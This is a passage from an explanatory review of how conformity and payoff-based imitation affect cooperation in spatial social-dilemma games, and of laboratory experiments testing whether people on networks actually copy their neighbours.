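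But cooperators can't reach that state from a small minority. With α = 50% and the same payoffs, they must make up more than 62.5% of the population at the start, and anything less leads to full defection. Stronger conformity lowers this threshold towards 50% but never below it. A lone cooperator among defectors earns less than they do and is also in the minority, so both kinds of copying favour defection.

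### Conformists smooth the borders of clusters

On a lattice, cooperators can be a local majority even when they are rare overall. Szolnoki and Perc studied the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice with four neighbours, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. They made a fixed share of players conformists, and the rest used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. With enough conformists, cooperators dominated up to a T of about 1.5, beyond the limit of about 1.04 without them.

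In one run with T = 1.45 and 81% conformists, defectors spread quickly until only a small cluster of cooperators was left. The cluster then grew until almost everyone cooperated. If all players are conformists, cooperation wins only half the time, as follows from the symmetry argument, so the best share of conformists for cooperation is high but below 100%.

Conformists straighten the border of the cluster. On a straight border, each player has three neighbours with its own strategy and one with the other, so conformists keep their strategy. A conformist who sticks out into the other side's territory is outnumbered and usually switches to the other strategy. Payoff-driven players then tend to copy cooperators, because cooperators on a straight border earn more than defectors. When copying is partly random, borders usually become too ragged for this advantage to last, but conformity keeps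 them smooth.

When payoff-driven players are rare, most changes happen at steps in an otherwise straight border. A defector in the corner of a step has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, while one of the cooperators next to it earns 3, an advantage of 3 − 2T for cooperation. A cooperator at the end of the step earns 2, while the defector next to it earns 2T, an advantage of 2T − 2 for defection. The two advantages are equal at T = 1.25, so Szolnoki and Perc estimate that cooperators advance when T is below that value. The estimate includes only the most common changes, and cooperators do better in the simulations than it predicts.

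Szolnoki and Perc also found that conformists help in the donation game, where cooperators on a lattice can barely survive otherwise. Part of this help seems to depend on conformists never changing how they learn. Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, let players copy a neighbour's way of learning as well as its strategy. Half the players were conformists at the start, and the noise was the same. Deep in the strict prisoner's dilemma range, both conformist and payoff-driven cooperators soon died out, as they would have without conformists. The mixture did extend full cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, where defecting isn't always the better choice.

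### Hubs that follow the crowd

On scale-free networks, conformity can remove the advantage that hubs give cooperators, because a conformist hub follows its neighbours, however little they earn.

Peña and colleagues simulated scale-free networks with summed payoffs and an average of eight neighbours. With T = 1.35 and no conformity, the share of cooperators slowly rose to about 90%. With conformity, the population quickly became all cooperators or all defectors. In one run, the largest hub cooperated at first, but many of its neighbours defected in the early rounds. About round 100, the hub conformed and defected too, and cooperation soon vanished around it.

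Once players conformed at least 20% of the time, these networks supported no more cooperation than rings. Raising the initial share of cooperators from 45% to 55% could also reverse the outcome on these networks. On rings, conformity helped cooperators even when they started as a minority.

Szolnoki and Perc found that conformists helped cooperation on scale-free networks when players averaged their payoffs, which already removes most of the hubs' advantage. When players summed their payoffs, conformists made little difference or did slight harm. *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016) therefore examines which players conform, and finds that cooperation does best when the conformists have few neighbours or little influence.

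Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, find a similar contrast in group games. Their 1,000 players have four neighbours on average, and each combines proportional imitation with conformity in its own fixed proportions. Without conformity, a few isolated defectors survive on a ring where everyone has four neighbours, even when contributions are multiplied by r = 4, because they earn more than the cooperators around them. Weak conformity is enough to remove them, and everyone ends up cooperating.

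On scale-free networks, moderate conformity reduces cooperation at r = 3. Under strong conformity, about half the runs end in full cooperation at any r of 3 or more, and some end in cooperation at r = 2 or below, where cooperators otherwise die out. Players who mostly ignore payoffs also ignore much of the gain from cooperating, so the outcome depends largely on chance. On small-world networks, which are rings with a few links moved at random, conformity has almost no effect on the average level of cooperation.

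### Why conformity slows the spread between groups

Conformity helps a cluster of cooperators expand along its border, but it works against a cooperator who arrives alone. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (Molleman, Pen and Weissing, 2013) models a population of separate well-mixed groups. Players usually copy members of their own group, by payoff or by conformity. Occasionally, a player compares its payoff with that of someone in another group and may copy them. These contacts are so rare that each group becomes uniform again before the next one. Members of cooperating groups earn more, so they are more likely to be copied, but cooperation takes over a defecting group only if it spreads from the one new cooperator to everyone else.

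The same equations give the following results for groups of ten in the donation game with averaged payoffs, c = 1 and β = 1. Players who conform switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2d)), where d is the share of the group using the other strategy minus the share using their own. The last column is the benefit above which cooperating groups increase relative to defecting ones, if β is also 1 for copying between groups.

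| Copying within the group | One cooperator converts a defecting group | One defector converts a cooperating group | Benefit b needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By payoff only | 0.008% | 63% | 10 |
| Half by payoff, half at random | 0.55% | 38% | 5.2 |
| Half by payoff, half by conformity | 0.17% | 15% | 5.5 |

Conformity seems to help cooperators a lot compared with copying by payoff alone. But it also replaces half of the payoff-based copying, and payoff-based copying works against cooperators within a group. Molleman and colleagues therefore compare conformity with random copying, which replaces the same amount. Conformity protects cooperating groups better than random copying does, but it reduces a lone cooperator's chance of converting a defecting group by even more. Throughout the range they tested, a single cooperator was less likely to convert the whole population with conformity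 than with random copying.

They also point to simulations in which successful groups replace entire other groups, instead of cooperation spreading one player at a time. Conformity can then help cooperators, because none of them has to win over a defecting majority alone.

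## Do people copy their neighbours in this way?

Simulated players copy by whatever rule the researcher chooses. To find out what people do, several research groups have run the game with volunteers. Each volunteer sits at a computer and occupies one point on a virtual network. In each round, volunteers make a single choice that applies to all their neighbours, then see what the neighbours did and usually what they earned. Most of these experiments also include a comparison in which the computer gives everyone new neighbours after every round, so clusters can't last.

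### How strongly do payoffs steer people?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 German biology students play in groups of 16 on 4 × 4 lattices, with four neighbours each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator and 10 cents from another defector, while a cooperator earned 30 cents from a cooperator and nothing from a defector. This is the donation game with b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, with 10 cents added to every payoff. Neighbours stayed the same for 25 rounds in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. Cooperation started at about 70% in both kinds of group and declined in the same way, so keeping the same neighbours did not help cooperation.

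To measure selection strength, the researchers took each decision in which a player had a neighbour with the other strategy, and compared the player's payoff with that of the best-earning such neighbour. Fitting the Fermi rule gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. At this β, a player switches 62% of the time if that neighbour earned 40 cents more, the amount a defector saves per round, and 77% of the time if they earned €1 more.

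Traulsen and colleagues warn that selection this strong may mean the results of weak-selection theory don't apply. Those results hold only when β times the payoff gap is well below 1/N. For a gap of 40 cents the product is 0.48, about eight times 1/N when N is 16. Yet the players' imitation was also much noisier than the level at which cooperators do best in simulations. The fitted noise K is 83 cents, or 2.8 times b, while cooperators in the donation game on a square lattice do best when K is about 0.3 times b.

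The Fermi rule also gives cooperators and defectors the same probability of switching strategy for a given payoff difference, but the students' switching rates depended on which strategy they were using. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted cooperators and defectors separately, cooperators switched about 66% of the time at equal payoffs and defectors about 48%.

Players often switched even when none of their neighbours had made the other choice. A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperated defected in the next round 28% of the time, and a defector whose four neighbours all defected cooperated 25% of the time. The first figure comes from only 45 cases, because cooperators rarely had four cooperating neighbours, and the second comes from 1,400. Most simulations assume far less random switching, or none.

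A simple model reproduced the decline in cooperation. In each round, a player either copies the best earner or picks a strategy at random. The fitted share of random choices is 76% in the first round and falls to about 30% by the 25th. With this much randomness, clusters of cooperators break up as soon as they form, and the model gives almost the same level of cooperation with fixed neighbours as with changing ones. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment, likewise concludes that random exploration prevents the lattice from helping cooperators, at least for as long as an experiment can last.

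### Do people copy the best earner?

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) followed Nowak and May's simulations as closely as they could, using a lattice they wanted to be large enough for clusters to form. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. The students played a weak prisoner's dilemma that paid 7 cents for mutual cooperation and 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, so T was about 1.43. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with changing neighbours, then 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

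Simulations of copy-the-best on the same lattice, with the same payoffs, ended with either no cooperators or almost all cooperators, depending on the starting pattern. Neither happened in the experiment. Cooperation began above 50%, fell over about 25 rounds to a low level, and then hardly changed. Cooperation started at only 32% in the third part, and stayed near 20% throughout the part with changing neighbours.

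Even so, more than 70% of the students' moves matched the move of the best earner in view. The researchers then kept each student's sequence of moves but shuffled the students' positions on the lattice a thousand times. The moves matched about as often in the shuffled data, where copying was impossible because the new neighbours had never seen each other. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported having copied the best earner.

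Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found the same problem in the German data. About 75% of moves matched the best earner's, and the share rose during the game. But the best earner was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected, for any reason, seemed to be copying. If defection is the best-paid move in 95% of neighbourhoods, players who ignore their neighbours and defect 75% of the time will still match the best earner 72.5% of the time. The actual match rate followed the level of defection almost exactly. Reshuffling showed slightly more copying than chance would produce, which was statistically significant because there were thousands of decisions.

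The researchers then simulated the rules with values fitted to the students' behaviour, including on much larger lattices. The lattice mattered only under copy-the-best with no random switching, which doesn't describe the students. It is therefore unlikely that cooperation failed only because the lattices in the experiment were so small.

### Moody conditional cooperation

The Madrid researchers also checked whether players respond to their neighbours' moves instead of their neighbours' earnings. They found a pattern they called *moody conditional cooperation*. Cimini and Sánchez (2014) give a formula for it in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*. A player who cooperated in the last round does so again with probability px + r, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. A player who defected cooperates with a fixed probability q, whatever the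 neighbours did. The values of p, q and r come from fitting the formula to the players' moves.

In the third part of the Madrid experiment, students who had just cooperated were more than 50% likely to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely the more of their neighbours had cooperated.

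Not everyone behaved like this. In the first part, the researchers classified 125 students as conditional cooperators, 41 as people who always or mostly defected, and three as people who always or mostly cooperated. In the third part, the numbers were 91, 69 and nine. A model with this mixture reproduced the level of cooperation, the spread of earnings and the differences between individuals. A model in which everyone followed the average pattern got the level of cooperation right but made the players too similar.

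If players cooperated until they were disappointed and then defected for good, the data from the early rounds would still look like conditional cooperation. To check for this, the researchers compared the first 20 rounds with the last 20. In the third part, behaviour was the same in both. In the first part, the only change was a lower chance of cooperating after a defection.

The cause of the pattern is less clear. In Madrid, it disappeared when neighbours changed every round, and students who had just cooperated became less likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had done so. The researchers take this as a sign that the pattern comes from reciprocity, which is pointless towards people one won't meet again. But in the German groups, the pattern was almost the same with fixed and changing neighbours. Experience may explain the difference, because the Madrid students had already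 played 47 rounds together when their neighbours began to change, whereas the German students with changing neighbours were new to the game.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulates populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and finds the same level of cooperation in a well-mixed population as on very different networks.

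Cimini and Sánchez asked how people might come to behave this way. They simulated players who were all moody conditional cooperators but had different values of p, q and r, which they revised after each round. When players copied these values from their neighbours by any of the usual rules, usually one set of values took over. Which set took over differed from run to run, and the final level of cooperation depended on the network. When players instead used reinforcement learning and hoped for a payoff midway between P and R, cooperation settled near 30% on every network, much as in the earlier comparison of seven update rules, and the values of p, q and r came close to those in the experiments. When they hoped for more than R, cooperation was about 50%, and when they hoped for less than P, the outcome again depended on the network.

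### People on an uneven network

The largest experiment tested whether hubs help cooperators, as they do in simulations with summed payoffs. For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. They placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where players had between two and 16 neighbours. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment. The pupils played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with changing ones.

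Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, and the two curves were almost identical. Players with many neighbours cooperated about as often as players with few, although there were too few hubs to be sure this held for them. Moody conditional cooperation appeared on both networks. The largest payoff difference that players saw in their neighbourhood didn't predict their next move.

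However, the experiment's screens showed each neighbour's earnings per game instead of their total, so that nobody could work out how many neighbours the others had. In the simulations where hubs help cooperators, players compare total earnings, and averaging removes most of the hubs' advantage. The experiment thus shows that people on an uneven network don't cooperate more when they see averaged earnings. It didn't test whether they would copy a hub that visibly earned ten times as much as they did.

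Everyone on the lattice has four neighbours, so averages and totals give the same information. The result there does count against copy-the-best, under which many cooperators could have survived with these payoffs, but not against the Fermi rule, under which cooperators on the square lattice die out once T passes about 1.08.

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a public goods game online, on five networks that ranged from separate cliques to a random network. Which network a group played on had no significant effect on average contributions.

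In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), groups of 20 played on an 8 × 8 grid, and after each choice a player could step to an adjacent empty square. Cooperation fell from about 40% to about 20%. Small clusters of cooperators formed, but within a few rounds those at the edge grew tired of being exploited and either left or defected. Under copy-the-best, a cooperator at the edge keeps cooperating because a cooperator further in earns more, but these players could not see what anyone else earned. Those who cooperated some of the time still showed the moody pattern, so that pattern doesn't depend on seeing earnings.

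### Does b/c > k predict when people cooperate?

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) suggests a reason for these failures. Under the death-birth rule and weak selection, a network favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, k, and most earlier experiments had not met that condition. The German students, for example, had four neighbours but a b/c of only 3.

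In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played the donation game in groups of about eight. Each group formed a ring, so everyone had two neighbours, and b/c was 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when the neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online, in groups of about 24. It combined benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours (k), for 15 rounds. The condition b/c > k held in three of the nine combinations: two neighbours with a ratio of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with a ratio of 6. In these three, taken together, cooperation was stable in the second half of the game, while it continued to fall in the other six. Cooperators also ended up next to other cooperators, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. With changing neighbours, cooperation declined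 even when b/c was above k.

Because b/c is larger on average where the condition holds, a large benefit alone could have produced the difference in final cooperation. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for b/c, but it was only just significant (p = 0.047).

Players also switched at random less often when the condition held. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other games. At the lower rate, theory requires a ratio of 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, which all three combinations meet. Rand and colleagues suggest that the German students switched so often because they correctly saw that cooperation was unlikely to succeed. If so, modellers can't measure the rate of random switching once and use it everywhere.

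Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, chose payoffs that meet the same condition. Two cooperators earned 5 points each, two defectors earned 1 point each, and a defector earned 6 points against a cooperator, who got nothing. This is the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, with 1 point added to every payoff. The 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, played 50 rounds in groups of 16, on 4 × 4 lattices with four neighbours each. The researchers expected 45–60% cooperation, based on Rand and colleagues' results. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

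Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that the condition b/c > k may need revising, but this is the version for large populations. The exact threshold for b/c is k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which is 7 for 16 players with four neighbours each. The table applies this formula to each experiment. For games that are not donation games, the ratio compared with the threshold is (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), which equals b/c in the donation game.

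| Experiment | Players | Neighbours | Ratio in the game | Ratio needed | Stable cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | no |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | about 8 | 2 | 6 | about 3 | yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | yes |
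| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | yes |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | no |

With the exact threshold, the theory predicts the Brussels result, and the only exception is the large Spanish lattice. Rand and colleagues point out that the Spanish experiment ran only once on each network, and that teenagers may try out different choices more than adults do. One could equally say that, of these lattices, only the Spanish one comes close to the large populations for which the rule was first derived.

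Even if the threshold of k predicts when people cooperate, they may not copy in the way the theory assumes. The benefit-to-cost ratio has to exceed k under the death-birth rule, but k + 2 under the imitation rule, which includes a person's own payoff. Two of Rand and colleagues' three successful combinations only equal k + 2. Under the Fermi rule, no ratio is large enough.

Rand and colleagues themselves mention a simpler explanation for the rule's success. When b is more than kc, one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore keep cooperating when b/c is above k, without copying anybody. Having few neighbours also helps reciprocity, because each neighbour notices a defection more. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment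 without a network in which pairs of players cooperated more as the game went on, while groups of three to five did not.

### Hiding what the neighbours earn

Payoff-based copying requires information about payoffs, so the most direct test is to withhold it. Grujić and Lenaerts did this with four of their nine groups. The 64 players in those groups saw only their neighbours' moves, while the other 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings.

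Overall cooperation and earnings didn't differ significantly between the two treatments, but individual decisions did. The fitted model gives these probabilities of switching strategy.

| Neighbour's lead in points | Earnings hidden | Earnings shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 35% | 44% |
| 20 | 41% | 60% |

The slope of this relationship, β, is a selection strength, about 0.064 per point when players see earnings and 0.026 when they don't. Multiplying β by b makes it comparable across experiments, and gives 0.32 for the Brussels players who saw earnings and 0.36 for the German students. The two teams set up their models quite differently, so the agreement may be partly luck.

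Players who couldn't see their neighbours' earnings still switched more often when a neighbour was ahead. A neighbour's lead is correlated with things players can see, such as how many of their neighbours defected, so about 40% of the apparent selection strength remains even when players can't compare payoffs. The German experiment had no treatment with hidden earnings, so part of its β of 1.2 may also come from this correlation.

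Seeing earnings also made people about 4 percentage points less likely to cooperate, after controlling for their own last move and their neighbours' moves. In the same analysis, having cooperated in the last round raised the chance of cooperating by 35 points, and each cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3.

These numbers also give the level at which cooperation should settle. Let x be the share of cooperators. In the treatment with hidden earnings, the chance of cooperating is 0.215, plus 0.352 for players who have just cooperated, plus 0.027 for each cooperating neighbour. On a lattice where everyone has four neighbours, players have 4x cooperating neighbours on average, however the cooperators are arranged. So x = 0.215 + 0.352x + 0.110x, which gives x = 40%. With earnings shown, 0.177 replaces 0.215 and x is 33%. Both are close to the observed levels. Clusters make no difference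 in this simple version of the model, because a cooperating neighbour adds the same amount whether or not the player cooperated last time.

The p-values make the evidence for an effect of seeing earnings look stronger than it is, because the analysis counts each of the 7,200 decisions as a separate data point. The decisions come from 144 people in nine groups, and people in the same group influence each other. Rand and colleagues adjusted for this in their own experiments. Grujić and Lenaerts also acknowledge that players may have reacted emotionally to being behind, without intending to imitate the neighbour who was ahead.

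An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no difference between players who saw each neighbour's payoff and players who saw only the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. This may be because both groups had enough information to copy whichever strategy did better.

### What would tell copying from reciprocity?

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared the German experiment with the two Spanish ones and concluded that all three support moody conditional cooperation, while none gives significant evidence for copy-the-best or pairwise comparison. The Brussels results show why the explanations are hard to separate: the Fermi rule, which compares payoffs, produces almost exactly the moody pattern. A player with more cooperating neighbours earns more, so under this rule it is less likely to switch, whether from cooperation to defection or from defection to cooperation.

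A better test uses the fact that a neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's own neighbours. Suppose a cooperator in the Brussels game has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, and so earns 10 points. If neither defector has any other cooperating neighbour, they earn 9 points each. If one of them instead has four cooperating neighbours, it earns 24. A moody conditional cooperator is equally likely to defect in both cases, because two of four neighbours cooperated, but a player who copies by payoff is more likely to defect in the second. With the slope fitted to the groups who saw earnings, that player's chance of defecting rises from about 28% to about 50%.

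The finding from Aragón that payoff differences didn't predict moves is evidence against this kind of copying, and the Brussels finding is evidence for it. But in both experiments the situations arose from the players' own choices, and some combinations of moves and earnings were rare. Researchers could avoid this by using computer-controlled neighbours and setting their moves and earnings separately. Suri and Watts have already run group games with artificial players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing.

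A second test is whether players' own last move directly affects their next one, as it does in the moody account. Under copying, the last move matters only because it affects what the player earned and which neighbours have a different strategy. Under the Fermi rule, a player who has just cooperated should therefore be as likely to switch as one who has just defected, if they have equal earnings and equally successful neighbours. In the German data, cooperators switched more often than defectors at equal payoffs. The Fermi rule would need an extra preference for defection to account for this.

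Pure copying can't explain why a player surrounded by defectors starts to cooperate, but this is a weak test of whether people copy, because modellers can add random switching to any copying rule. A better test is whether this kind of switching depends on the players' prospects. Rand and colleagues found a lower rate of it where b/c exceeded k, which suggests that it does.

There are other possible explanations besides these two. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data from Aragón with a model in which players weigh their own gain against doing what others do. Conditional cooperators may also care about payoffs without copying anyone. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) studies how the incentive to defect affects conditional cooperation by varying the payoffs across eight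 games in which one player moves first.

People may also copy differently when they can choose their neighbours. In an experiment in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, both cooperation and defection spread between neighbours when ties were mostly fixed. When players could change their ties more easily, defection still spread, but players switched to cooperation fairly often whatever their neighbours did. Antonioni and colleagues note that cooperation did well in several other experiments where people could drop ties to defectors, even if changing a tie cost something.
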